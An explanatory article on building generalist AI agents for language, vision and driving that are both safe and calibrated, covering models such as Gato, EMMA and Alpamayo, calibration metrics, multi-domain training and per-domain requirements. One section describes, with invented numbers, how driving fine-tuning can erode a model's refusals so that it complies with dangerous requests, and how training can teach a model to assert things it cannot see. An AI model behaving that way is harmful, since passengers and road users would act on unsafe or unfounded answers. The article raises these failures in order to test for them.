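# Making generalist AI agents for language, vision and driving both safe and calibrated

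## What generalist agents are, and what safe and calibrated mean

A generalist agent is one AI model that does tasks in several domains and can act as well as answer. It uses the same weights, the numbers set by training, for every task. A domain is a kind of task with its own inputs, outputs and harms. In language, the model takes and returns text, and the harm is false or dangerous advice. In vision, it takes camera images and returns descriptions or positions of objects, and the harm usually comes later, when someone acts on an error such as a missed pedestrian. In driving, it returns a path for a vehicle, and the harm is a crash. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and text and outputs actions, such as robot motions or a vehicle's path.

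An agent is safe if it rarely causes harm, and calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A generalist agent has to be both in every domain with one set of weights.

The running example is a hypothetical car in which one model answers the passenger, reads the scene and drives. All numbers given for the car are invented. On a city street, the passenger asks why the car is slowing. The model finds a parked delivery van and a cyclist coming up beside it in the camera images, answers in a sentence, and plans a path that lets the cyclist through before the car passes the van. It gives each output a confidence, such as 0.9 for the answer, 0.95 for the cyclist detection and 0.999 for the path being free of collisions.

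### From Gato to Alpamayo

Gato, from the AI laboratory DeepMind, was the first well-known network to chat, caption images and control machines with the same weights. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained it on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. Specialist agents supplied most of the control data. On more than 450 of the tasks, Gato achieved over half the specialist's score, on a scale where random behaviour scores zero. The team limited the network to about 1.2 billion parameters (weights) so that it could control a real robot in real time, a constraint that also applies to driving.

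Two years later, the robotaxi company Waymo applied the idea to driving. In *EMMA*, Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) took Gemini, Google's language model that also accepts images, and trained it further on driving logs. They call the resulting model a generalist, meaning that it does several tasks within driving. It plans a path, locates other road users, traces the lanes and judges whether something blocks the road.

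Alpamayo 2 Super, which the chip maker NVIDIA released in 2026, is closer to the example car. It combines a 32-billion-parameter "reasoner" with a 2-billion-parameter action part. The reasoner interprets video from up to seven cameras, along with text and the car's recent motion. The model outputs future paths, written reasoning about the driving decision, high-level manoeuvres such as yielding or changing lanes, and answers to questions about the scene.

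### How one network handles words, pictures and a path

Generalist agents convert different kinds of data into tokens, small units that the network processes in sequence. Gato is a simple example. It represents each piece of text as an integer, using a fixed vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces. It splits an image into a sequence of squares, each 16 by 16 pixels. It scales a continuous quantity, such as the torque on a robot's joint, to between −1 and 1, then assigns it to one of 1,024 bins. The bins have their own integers, just above those of the word pieces, so torques and text share one vocabulary.

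Gato next turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. It looks up the vectors for text and actions in a table learned during training, while a small image network computes the vectors for the image squares. Words, pictures and motions now have the same form. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, then combines each vector with those before it and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training raises the probability of the token that actually followed. Reed and colleagues counted only text and action tokens in this training objective, so Gato never learned to predict images.

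Gato acts by sampling the tokens for one action, which software converts back into torques or button presses. After the action, new observations join the sequence and the cycle repeats.

In EMMA, Hwang and colleagues write everything except the camera images as ordinary text, including coordinates, with no special tokens for actions. In one of their examples, the prompt contains the instruction to go straight and the car's past positions, speeds and accelerations as decimal numbers. The output is 25 pairs of numbers that give the car's position over the next five seconds, the last about 32 metres ahead. Given a prompt to list the objects in the scene, the same weights produce boxes with positions and sizes. The team chose plain text so that all tasks could use what Gemini had learned in pretraining, and accepted that this made outputs longer.

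*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's account of an earlier model in the Alpamayo family, objects to writing a path as text because it is slow and does not ensure that a vehicle can physically follow the path. The Alpamayo design therefore uses a separate component, the action expert, to output the path. The main network takes in images, motion history and text as one sequence and generates its reasoning as text. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), each layer of the action expert reads the intermediate results that the matching layer of the main network has stored for every token. The path can therefore depend on both the cyclist in the image and the sentence about the cyclist.

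The action expert then turns random noise into a path. In training it receives a mixture z = (1 − t)ε + ta, where ε is noise, a is the action a real driver took and t is a random number between 0 and 1. It learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the action. In use it starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction in a few steps (ten in NVIDIA's sample code for Alpamayo 2 Super). In Alpamayo-R1 the output is 64 accelerations and curvatures, ten per second, which a simple model of vehicle motion converts into positions and headings.

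The domains in Alpamayo 2 Super share only the 32-billion-parameter reasoner, and another 2 billion parameters are used only for driving. A driving path generated from noise doesn't come with per-token probabilities as a text answer does, so engineers must get a confidence for it another way. Even text output doesn't guarantee a usable confidence. EMMA outputs object boxes as text, but the boxes have no individual scores.

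Shared weights do not guarantee agreement between outputs either. Hwang and colleagues often found that EMMA's path, detected objects and written rationale matched, but they warn that nothing ensures this. The example car could tell its passenger that it is waiting for the cyclist while outputting a path on which it does not wait.

### Research models and cars on the road

Gato and EMMA are research models. EMMA takes at most four video frames, cannot use lidar (laser ranging) or radar, and needs more computing power than conventional driving software. Alpamayo 2 Super is a development tool that NVIDIA offers for offline use in training smaller models, evaluating their driving and producing labelled data. The trade publication Verdict describes the intended next step as distillation, in which engineers train a small model to reproduce a large one's behaviour.

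NVIDIA built a smaller version, Alpamayo 2 Edge, to run inside the vehicle. According to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), it has a 2-billion-parameter reasoning backbone, can answer questions about the camera images, and takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn a camera image into a path on the company's car computer. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers about two and a half metres in that time. In December 2026, NVIDIA (2026) adapted the design for humanoid and four-legged robots, which can follow instructions phrased like speech in homes, offices and outdoors. NVIDIA released both versions for developers to adapt.

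Cars described as using Alpamayo have so far had a human driver on public roads. *Nvidia's Alpamayo AI platform for autonomous cars* (Kundu, January 2026) reported that the Mercedes-Benz CLA would be the first passenger car to have it, as a driver-assistance feature. *自動運転AI「Alpamayo」を体験、考えて走るAIの実力…GTC 2026* (Response.jp, 2026) describes a 40-minute ride around San José in March, during which a company representative explained that the learned model runs in parallel with a classical driving system. The Alpamayo label therefore does not mean that one network drives the car. *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* (La Rocco) reports that the assistant Mercedes developed with NVIDIA has launched in China and North America and is due in Stuttgart and Munich at the end of 2026. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it at all times.

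Robotaxi plans are at an earlier stage. The ride-hailing company Bolt has chosen NVIDIA's Alpamayo Stack, which again pairs a reasoning model with classical perception and planning, for at least 25,000 Lucid cars. From 2027, the first cars will only collect data in Madrid, initially without riders, and even that still needs regulators' approval (Lambert, 2026, *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*).

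Waymo carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, and *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) puts the distance driven this way at more than 170 million miles by the end of 2025. The model behind this service is related to EMMA but built differently. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes its two components as an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, and a vision-language model, trained with Gemini, for rare situations that need interpretation. Parts of the generalist design are therefore in driverless service, but none of these companies yet describes operating a driverless car like the one in the example, where a single network both drives and talks to the passenger.

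### Safety as a rate, calibration as a match

Safety here means the rate of a stated kind of harm per unit of exposure, under stated conditions. People can check the claim that a car is safe if it is stated as, for instance, "fewer than one injury crash per ten million kilometres on dry city streets". Tsui's slides state safety this way. They report 82% to 92% fewer crashes than an average human driver in three classes (airbag deployment, any injury, and serious injury or worse), over the same distance in the cities where Waymo operates. The comparison is Waymo's own and covers only those cities. A rate for the language domain needs a different unit of exposure, as in harmful answers per million questions. If the example car's model tells the passenger that it is safe to open the door while the cyclist is passing, that answer counts as harm even though the driving was faultless.

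Calibration is a match between two numbers. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, define it for robots as follows. Let C be the confidence that the system reports and let Y be 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. The system is perfectly calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c for every c between 0 and 1.

When an agent is calibrated, 80% of the cases it gives a confidence of 0.8 turn out right. This definition needs a clear criterion of success and always refers to a population of cases. Suppose the example car gives a confidence of 0.8 to 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right, and to 1,000 object detections, of which 700 are right. Its confidence matches its accuracy exactly over all 2,000 cases, but it is underconfident in language and overconfident in vision. A single pooled figure for a generalist agent can therefore hide important miscalibration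 within each domain.

The population can also change after testing. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained or tested in and those it is used in. If the car identifies cyclists with 0.95 confidence and is right 95 times in 100 on dry summer days, it is calibrated for those days. In the first snow, it may still give 0.95 confidence but be right only 70 times in 100. A safety rate also depends on the conditions in which it is measured.

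Safety and calibration don't imply each other. A car that correctly reports a 5% risk of a crash on every trip is perfectly calibrated, but at two trips a day it will crash about every ten days on average. A car that never moves causes no crashes but is useless, and it is also badly calibrated if it reports a 90% chance of arrival. A more realistic example is a car that crashes once in a million trips but reports a 1% risk each time. It is safe by most standards, but its passengers will soon learn to ignore the reported risk.

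### Measuring confidence on ten trials

Calibration also leaves something out. Suppose the example car tries to pass a parked van ten times and succeeds seven times, where success means that no human has to step in. Two versions of the model, A and B, drive identically and differ only in the confidence they assign before each attempt.

| | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
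| Model A | 0.7 every time | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.9 on the seven successes, 0.5 on the three failures | 0.22 | 0.082 | 1 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and success rate across groups of cases with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Model A has one group, with confidence and success rate both at 0.7, so its ECE is zero. Model B has two groups. Its seven cases at 0.9 confidence all succeed, a gap of 0.1, and its three cases at 0.5 all fail, a gap of 0.5. Its ECE is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22. The result depends on the grouping. If all ten of B's cases are in one group, the mean confidence is 0.78 and the success rate is 0.7, so the ECE falls to 0.08.

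The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. For A it is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21, and for B it is (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.5²) / 10 = 0.082. Zollo and Zemel point out that the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that, on average, a forecaster gets the best score by stating the true probability.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, or how well confidence separates successes from failures, regardless of how high or low the confidence is overall. It is the chance that a random success gets higher confidence than a random failure, with ties counting half. Seven successes and three failures make 21 pairs. Every pair is a tie in Model A, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. In Model B, the success has higher confidence in all 21 pairs, so its AUROC is 1.

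So B does much worse than A on ECE but much better on the Brier score, because the Brier score measures both calibration and discrimination. For cases grouped by confidence, it equals the average squared calibration gap, minus the average squared distance between each group's success rate and the overall rate, plus a constant that depends only on the overall rate, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Model A has no calibration gap and its success rates match the overall rate, so its score is 0.21. Model B's average squared gap is 0.082, but its groups always succeed or always fail, so the average squared distance is at its maximum of 0.21, which cancels the constant and leaves a score of 0.082.

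Model B is more helpful in use. A rule that stops the car whenever confidence is below 0.7 would prevent all three of B's failures without blocking any of its successes. No such rule works for model A, because it gives all ten attempts the same confidence, so any threshold allows all of them or none. B's fault is also easier to fix. With enough further trials, an engineer could establish that B almost always succeeds when its confidence is 0.9 and almost never when it is 0.5, and correct the numbers. Correcting A's number would not show which attempts will fail.

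People want safety and calibrated, discriminating confidence together because a low accident rate is an average over many trips, but each decision concerns a single case. Zollo and Zemel give the example of a robot about to handle something valuable and fragile. If it can express its uncertainty accurately, someone can clarify the instruction or take over before anything breaks. The example car's passenger, with a hand on the door, benefits from a model that is rarely wrong, but also needs some sign of whether this answer might be wrong.

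## Deciding how much one model should do

The first design choice is how much one model should do, because this determines what the engineers later have to measure and prove. For the example car, they could use a single model for everything. They could also train one general model, copy it, and train each copy further in one domain, which produces specialised copies with different weights. Or they could use separate models with no common origin, such as a compact planner of their own and a chatbot from a supplier. Hybrids are common. Alpamayo 2 Super, for example, lies between a single model and specialised copies because it has a shared reasoner but an action part used only for driving.

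### The case for breadth and the case against

The main argument for breadth is that it helps a model handle rare events. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), a report on a driving model by Alibaba's Qwen team and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, points out that no finite set of driving data covers every situation a car will meet. The car must sometimes rely on knowledge from other sources. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives the example of a police officer using hand signals at the site of a collision. The logs used to train a driving-only planner may contain very few such scenes, but the text and pictures used to pretrain a broader model probably include police officers, gestures and crashes in many other contexts.

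Training in one domain may also help a model in another. In *ACE-Brain-0*, Gong, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that cars, drones and robot arms differ in shape and movement but all must locate things in three dimensions. A model that learns this skill once should need less data for each machine.

Manufacturers also have a good commercial reason to want one model to do more. According to *Qwen-Drive-1.0*, carmakers are moving the cockpit functions and the driving system onto one shared computer, and a model that serves both saves the cost of a second model. That saving has no bearing on whether the car is safer.

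The first argument against training one model on many tasks is that the tasks can interfere with each other. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the current examples. If driving and robotics examples require opposite changes to the same weight, the steps partly cancel when the data is mixed. If the model trains on one kind of data after the other, the later training can overwrite what the model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

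A broad model also has more ways to fail. If the shared part of the example car's model misses the cyclist, then the detection, the path and the answer to the passenger can all be wrong at once, and their agreement will look reassuring. A language input gives outsiders another way to influence the vehicle. Safety is also harder to prove, because a change made for one domain can alter behaviour in all the others.

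### What joint training gains and loses

The best evidence on whether transfer outweighs interference comes from experiments that train the same base model on different mixtures of data. In *MiMo-Embodied*, Hao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe a 7-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars. They tested it on 17 robotics and 12 driving benchmarks (standard tests) and concluded that the two domains "mutually reinforce one another". Their headline results cannot establish this, because the finished model differs from its rivals in many ways. A smaller comparison, with average scores out of 100, does bear on the claim.

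| Training after the base model | Robotics | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 32.7 |
| Robotics only | 57.4 | 32.3 |
| Driving only | 44.5 | 57.4 |
| Both, mixed together | 59.2 | 55.2 |
| Full four-stage recipe | 63.7 | 63.4 |

Training on the mixed data raised the robotics score by 1.8 points over robotics-only training but lowered the driving score by 2.2 points compared with driving-only training. Robotics training alone did not improve driving, and driving training alone made the model worse at robotics. Most of that drop in robotics was in affordance prediction (finding the part of an object to grasp or the place to put it down), where the score fell from 38.7 to 26.3. Spatial understanding rose by a point.

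Hao and colleagues trained the mixed and single-domain models on about the same number of tokens. If that number is the total across all domains, the mixed model saw less driving data than the driving-only model, and its lower driving score may reflect that as well as interference from the other domains. The gain in robotics would then be more impressive, because the mixed model also saw less robotics data.

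The full recipe scores higher than every other row in both domains. It trains on general and robotics data first, then adds driving, then examples with written reasoning, and ends with reinforcement learning. In that last stage, the model tries several answers and training favours those that score well. Hao and colleagues say that training in stages removes the interference. But the last two stages add kinds of training that the other rows lack, so the 8-point gain in driving over simple mixing could come from those stages rather than from the order of the domains.

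Gong and colleagues tested the order more directly. Their model, ACE-Brain-0, has 8 billion parameters and covers general, spatial, driving, aerial and robotic tasks. They trained it as follows:

1. Train the base model on general image-and-text instructions, then on spatial questions such as distances, layouts and changes of viewpoint.
2. Make two copies of this spatial model. Train one on driving and the other on drone images.
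3. Merge the base model, the spatial model and the two specialists into one set of weights, without using any data.
4. Train the merged model on robotics and first-person video.
5. Finish with reinforcement learning on 100,000 examples from the spatial, driving, drone and robotics data.

The merge in step 3 works layer by layer. Let τᵢ be the change that training made to a layer of specialist i, so its weights minus those of the base model. The merged change τ is the one that minimises

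Σᵢ ‖(τ − τᵢ)τᵢᵀ‖² / ‖τᵢ‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The difference τ − τᵢ is how far the merged layer departs from specialist i. Training builds up τᵢ out of the inputs that the layer received, so the rows of τᵢ can stand in for those inputs, and multiplying by τᵢᵀ estimates how much the departure would matter on them. The merged layer is therefore free to depart from the driving specialist in directions that driving data hardly used. Dividing by ‖τᵢ‖² keeps the specialist with the largest changes from dominating.

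Gong and colleagues compared this procedure with mixing all the data and with training on one domain after another, using the same total training budget for each. The driving column shows the average score on three tests in which the model answers questions about traffic scenes.

| | Spatial | Driving | Drones | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 51.6 | 47.0 | 37.8 | 52.7 |
| Separate specialists | 72.5 | 72.6 | 54.3 | 58.1 |
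| All data mixed | 68.0 | 65.3 | 45.7 | 56.8 |
| One domain after another | 67.6 | 70.1 | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| Merged, then robotics | 78.5 | 72.0 | 50.9 | 59.7 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 79.1 | 72.1 | 54.1 | 60.0 |

Simple mixing scored lower than separate specialists in all four domains, by more than 7 points in driving. The final merged model scored half a point lower than the specialists in driving and 0.2 points lower in drones, but higher in the other two domains. None of the 24 benchmarks used for ACE-Brain-0 tests general knowledge, so it is unknown how much of that the model kept.

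The same work has the strongest evidence for transfer. A driving specialist trained directly from the base model scored 58.1, while one trained from the spatial model scored 72.6. In robotics, the specialist trained directly scored slightly below the base model, and the one trained from the spatial model scored 5.4 points above it. Part of the advantage may come from the extra spatial training itself. Even so, the 14.5-point gap in driving is much larger than any effect of mixing driving with robotics in either study, which suggests that what a model learns first matters more than how many domains it covers.

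These results favour training separately and combining afterwards. *ME-VLM* (2026), a report from the carmaker Li Auto, describes a similar approach with a different method of combining. The team trains one expert for physical tasks and another for digital ones such as using software tools. A single student model then attempts the tasks, and the experts supervise it in the situations its own attempts lead to. Both approaches produce one model, so the separation helps training but no longer exists when the result is tested.

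### What survives driving training

*Qwen-Drive-1.0* addresses how much general ability a model keeps after learning to drive. The team started from Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that takes text and images. They added a perception head, which outputs object boxes and a map of the surroundings, and a planner with about 1.1 billion parameters. They first trained the perception head alone, then together with the shared model on a mixture of 56% driving questions and similar text tasks, 31% general ones and 13% 3D perception. Finally, they froze the shared weights and trained only the planner, first to imitate recorded drives and then by reinforcement learning.

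On ten tests of general knowledge, reasoning and recognition, the average fell from 67.40 for the base model to 66.41. On five spatial tests it rose from 52.99 to 53.96, and on questions about driving it rose from 63.52 to 69.43. Within these averages, the score for counting objects dropped by about 4 points, which matters because a car has to notice, for example, a second child behind the first.

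The team credits the general data in the mixture with helping to preserve these abilities. This is plausible, but their comparison of training mixtures has no version without the general data, so it does not measure how much that data helped. In the same comparison, the team trained one planner on top of the original Qwen3.5-4B and another on top of the fully adapted model. On a score based on human ratings of driving quality, the first planner got 7.88 and the second got 7.96, while a human driver gets 8.13. Teaching the shared model about driving in words and in 3D therefore made surprisingly little difference to the planned path on this test.

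A model can even score much lower than another on driving questions and still drive as well or better. Alpamayo-1.5, an earlier driving model from NVIDIA, averaged 33.33 on the driving questions, less than half of Qwen-Drive's score. But in a simulator where the car's actions changed what happened next, Alpamayo-1.5 travelled further between at-fault events, scoring 0.45 against Qwen-Drive's 0.37. Both models had at-fault close encounters in 11% of scenarios.

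Tests of general knowledge and scene understanding measure capability, not safety or calibration. A model could become much more confident in its mistakes while its average accuracy on these tests stayed within one point.

Even as measures of capability, the scores depend heavily on who runs the test. Hao and colleagues report that MiMo-Embodied kept its general abilities, scoring 52.08 on the standard version of MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with images. The Qwen team ran the same model under its own protocol and got 27.40. The team's average for the model over the ten general tests was 26.53, counting invalid answers as zero, and the model produced no valid result on three of them. The Qwen team is comparing a competitor's model with its own, and the low average may reflect answer formats more than knowledge. An engineer choosing a base model should rerun the tests with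 the prompts the product will use.

### Losing safety behaviour along the way

Refusals are especially vulnerable to further training. A language model refuses dangerous requests because post-training made it more likely to, and that tendency is stored in the same weights as everything else it learned. When engineers then train the model on driving, the training objective rewards only correct driving answers unless someone includes examples of refusals. The training can therefore change the weights in ways that weaken refusals without lowering any driving score.

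The driving data can add to the problem. Driving question sets consist largely of direct questions with direct answers, so the model gets a lot of practice at complying. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* also criticises existing driving benchmarks because many of their reference answers cannot be inferred from the images. Training on such answers would teach a model to state things it cannot see, when the safe response is to say that the image does not show them.

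Some measured losses are already large, although they concern a different behaviour. NVIDIA built Alpamayo-1.5 on Cosmos-Reason2, a model for reasoning about the physical world. In the Qwen team's general tests, the three sizes of Cosmos-Reason2 averaged between 47 and 61, and Alpamayo-1.5 averaged 14.65. On reading text in images, all three sizes scored at least 79.6 and Alpamayo-1.5 scored 3.2. Driving training probably didn't erase nearly all of the model's ability to read. For another test on which Alpamayo-1.5 did badly, the team suggests that it may have failed to follow the instructions, or that the input format did not suit it. The same could apply here. If so, the model lost the habit of answering as asked, which comes from post-training, as refusals do.

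This is evidence by analogy, because none of the benchmarks in the three comparisons consists of requests that a model ought to refuse. A simple, direct test would measure the refusal rate on such requests before and after driving training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the example car's base model refuses 97 of 100 dangerous requests, such as how to switch off the seat-belt warning for a child's seat, but only 80 after driving training. Its rate of unsafe compliance would have risen from 3% to 20%, and a one-point change in general knowledge would not reveal this.

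Once the Qwen team had frozen the shared weights, nothing they did to the planner could change how the model answers a given question. Training could damage refusals only in the earlier stage, while the shared weights were still changing, so an engineer would run the refusal tests then. Merging, by contrast, produces weights that no training run has reached, so a merged model needs its own test even if every specialist passed.

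### The dispute over a single opaque network

Companies that build driving systems disagree about how many tasks one model should handle, and each has built a product on its own approach. Waymo, which sells driverless rides, favours fewer and larger models. It says the industry's early practice of using separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights became impossible to maintain at scale. Larger models learn from data what is relevant, whereas older systems relied on "brittle human priors", meaning rules and categories that engineers chose in advance.

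Waymo nevertheless rejects a single, purely end-to-end network that turns raw pixels into steering commands, objecting that nobody can easily tell how such a network reached a decision. It therefore adds an independent validation layer that checks every proposed path, and calls this choice non-negotiable for driving without a human. Waymo says its lessons come from more than 200 million driverless miles. Those miles are evidence about the whole system, including its lidar and detailed maps, so they cannot show how a single network would have done on the same roads.

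The argument for end-to-end models is that separate modules lose information when they pass results to one another. If a detection module passes on only a cyclist's position and speed, the planner gets no sign that she has just looked over her shoulder, which often comes before a swerve. A network trained as a whole can learn to use the glance, because training adjusts every part of it towards better driving. *ME-VLM*, from the carmaker Li Auto, makes a related argument against pipelines that simply feed a planner's output into separate executors. It favours one model in which perception shapes decisions and the results of actions redirect perception.

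The positions are closer than their labels suggest. Waymo accepts the argument about human priors but does not remove every inspection point. The Qwen team builds one shared model but adds the perception head partly so that people can inspect what the model has understood of the scene. They mainly disagree about whether something outside the main network must be able to overrule it.

Inspecting a network's intermediate outputs reveals less about its decisions than it seems to. In Qwen-Drive, the planner takes the shared model's internal states as input, rather than the perception head's boxes or map, so the head could mark a cyclist correctly while the planned path fails to account for her. A correct map shows that the information was available to the model, but an engineer still has to show that the path depended on it.

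### What each design makes easier and harder to prove

With a single model, the engineers have one set of weights to test, and they can test talking and driving together, as the passenger will use them. They can measure, for example, whether a long conversation slows down the planning. But they have to repeat the tests for every domain after each update. If the team improves the example car's answers every month and its driving twice a year, always on different dates, it produces 14 new sets of weights a year. Each set needs fresh evidence about driving, although 12 of the updates were not meant to change it, as well as calibration and refusal rates for every domain.

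Specialised copies remove most of that burden. The team can update the language copy 12 times without changing the driving weights, so the driving evidence still holds as long as the inputs and available computing power stay the same. Only two updates a year raise the question of whether it still holds. But the team has to show that the copies agree, since the language copy may describe a plan that the driving copy does not have. It is also hard to defend a claim that the copies are independent, because they inherit the same blind spots from their base model. If both report a clear road, the second report adds less assurance than one from an unrelated model would. Three copies of a large model may also need more memory than a car has, and merging them to save space brings back the problems of a single model.

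Separate models let the team make the narrowest claims. The team can test the planner against a driving requirement and the chatbot against a language requirement, and replacing the chatbot does not change the planner. The team also has a stronger argument that the two will not fail together, though it is incomplete because the models may share cameras or training data. This design is hardest to defend for rare events. Because the planner lacks general knowledge, the team must show by other means that the car can handle the police officer's hand signals. The team also needs evidence that the connections between the models work. If the chatbot does not receive the planned path, it can only guess why the car is slowing, even if its answer sounds fluent.

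## Setting the safety and confidence requirements for each domain

Whichever design the team chooses, it needs requirements to test the result against. These requirements have to specify how often each output may be wrong and which event each confidence is the probability of. A requirement such as "the model shall be calibrated" specifies neither an error limit nor an event.

### Naming the event

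*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that every standard calibration measure needs a confidence and a judgement of correctness for each case. In the example car, each kind of output needs a different judgement of correctness. The rates below are invented.

| Output | Event the confidence refers to | Harm if it fails | Tolerable failure rate | Who bears the risk |
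|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Every statement in the answer is correct when the car gives it | The passenger acts on bad advice | 1 in 100 answers | The passenger, and anyone the passenger then endangers |
| Object label | The object is what the model says it is, within half a metre of the stated position | The path leaves too little room | 1 in 1,000 labels | Mostly cyclists and pedestrians |
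| Manoeuvre | The next ten seconds of driving end without a collision | Damage, injury or death | 1 in 12 million manoeuvres | Passengers, and road users who never chose to take part |

The last rate comes from a target of one collision per million kilometres. At an average of 30 kilometres per hour, the car covers about 83 metres in a ten-second manoeuvre, so it makes 12 manoeuvres per kilometre. In the opening example, the car's confidence that its path was free of collisions was 0.999. If that were its usual confidence and it were calibrated, the car would hit something about once in 1,000 manoeuvres, or every 83 kilometres. Nobody should allow a car with that collision rate on the road, even though 0.999 would be an excellent confidence for an answer.

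For driving, a team can start from the indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation suggested in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. If each manoeuvre lasts ten seconds, that is one death in 3.6 billion manoeuvres. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk.

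Each event must be defined in more detail before anyone can test it. For answers, the team has to decide how to count "I can't see that from here". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite the finding that most benchmarks give such a reply zero, the same as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better strategy. The team also has to choose which measure of confidence to use. A language model's confidence can be read from its token probabilities, from any confidence it states in words, or from the hedging in its phrasing, and one of these can be well calibrated while another is not. The passenger hears only the words, so the requirement for answers should apply to the stated confidence and the hedging.

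A single error limit for all answers is also too crude. A wrong answer about the year a bridge opened does no harm, but wrongly telling a passenger that they can open the door can injure a cyclist. The team would do better to set limits by the harm an error could cause, for example 1 in 100 for general questions and 1 in a million for advice about doors, seat belts or stepping into the road.

Calibration figures for vision cover only the objects that the model reports. A cyclist whom the model misses gets no label and no confidence score, so she is left out of them. The team therefore needs a separate limit on missed objects. It should also count each object once rather than once per video frame, because fifty frames of the same cyclist provide little more evidence than one.

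For driving, the definition must specify the time span, whether a collision counts when another driver hits the car while it is stationary, and how to score interventions. If a test driver brakes, nobody knows whether the car would have hit something, so counting that attempt as a success would overstate the model's safety.

### Why each domain needs its own figure

An earlier example showed that underconfidence in one domain can cancel overconfidence in another. The effect on a requirement is clearest in a test where the example car gives every output a confidence of 0.9. For driving, success in this test means that the test driver did not have to step in, since interventions are common enough to count.

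| | Cases | Stated confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 1,000 | 0.9 | 980 (98%) | 0.08 too low |
| Driving | 1,000 | 0.9 | 820 (82%) | 0.08 too high |
| Pooled | 2,000 | 0.9 | 1,800 (90%) | 0 |

The pooled ECE is 0, so the car would pass any limit on it, but anyone who planned for 100 interventions in 1,000 driving attempts would get 180. The team can't fix this with one correction for the whole model. Lowering every confidence to 0.82 would calibrate driving but double the gap between confidence and accuracy in language to 0.16.

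The pooled figure also changes with how often each domain is used. A planner produces paths constantly, while a passenger asks a few questions per trip. With 9,000 driving cases and 1,000 language cases, the same model is right 83.6% of the time and has a pooled ECE of 0.064, although its answers and driving have not changed.

A requirement should set a limit on calibration error for each domain and record whether the error is overconfidence or underconfidence. The team may reasonably allow less overconfidence in driving, because it puts people in danger, than underconfidence in answers, which makes the passenger doubt good information.

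### Calibration within many groups at once

Setting a separate confidence figure for each domain leaves the same problem within each domain, because the figure can hide differences between conditions. Suppose the team corrects the driving confidence to 0.82, and a quarter of the 1,000 attempts were at night. The car could have succeeded in 90% of the daytime attempts and 58% of the night attempts, which still averages 82%. The corrected figure would be right for driving as a whole, but too low for daytime and far too high for night.

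Multicalibration is a stricter requirement that addresses this. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to stop lenders and other institutions from using predictions that are right on average for a disadvantaged community but wrong for its creditworthy members. A model is multicalibrated for a chosen collection of groups if it is calibrated, within a tolerance α, in every group. The groups may overlap, so one attempt can belong to "night", "cyclist present" and "wet road" at once. There can also be many groups, such as one for every combination of four recorded attributes.

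Hébert-Johnson and colleagues achieve this with an algorithm that repeatedly looks for a group and a confidence level at which the stated confidence differs from the success rate by more than α, then moves the confidence for those cases towards the observed rate. Here are the 1,000 attempts divided by light and by whether a cyclist was present.

| | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Day, no cyclist | 600 | 558 (93%) |
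| Day, cyclist | 150 | 117 (78%) |
| Night, no cyclist | 200 | 124 (62%) |
| Night, cyclist | 50 | 21 (42%) |

Take "day", "night" and "cyclist present" as the groups, with α at 0.05 and every confidence at 0.82. The corrections could run as follows:

1. The night attempts succeed 58% of the time, so they move to 0.58.
2. The day attempts succeed 90% of the time, so they move to 0.90.
3. Among attempts with a cyclist, those now at 0.90 succeed 78% of the time and move to 0.78.
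4. Those with a cyclist at 0.58 succeed 42% of the time and move to 0.42.

The remaining gaps are 0.03 for daytime attempts without a cyclist and 0.04 for those at night, both within the tolerance, so the algorithm stops. It always stops, because every correction reduces the squared error by at least a fixed amount and that error cannot fall below zero. For the same reason, multicalibration does little harm to accuracy. For any starting model, correction increases the mean squared distance from the true probabilities by less than 6α, and a big correction is usually an improvement.

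The guarantee covers only the groups in the collection, and only those that the data can identify. If the car doesn't record whether the road is icy, no correction can protect the icy trips. Each group also has to make up a minimum share of the cases. The running time of the general algorithm grows in proportion to the number of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no method is fast for every collection.

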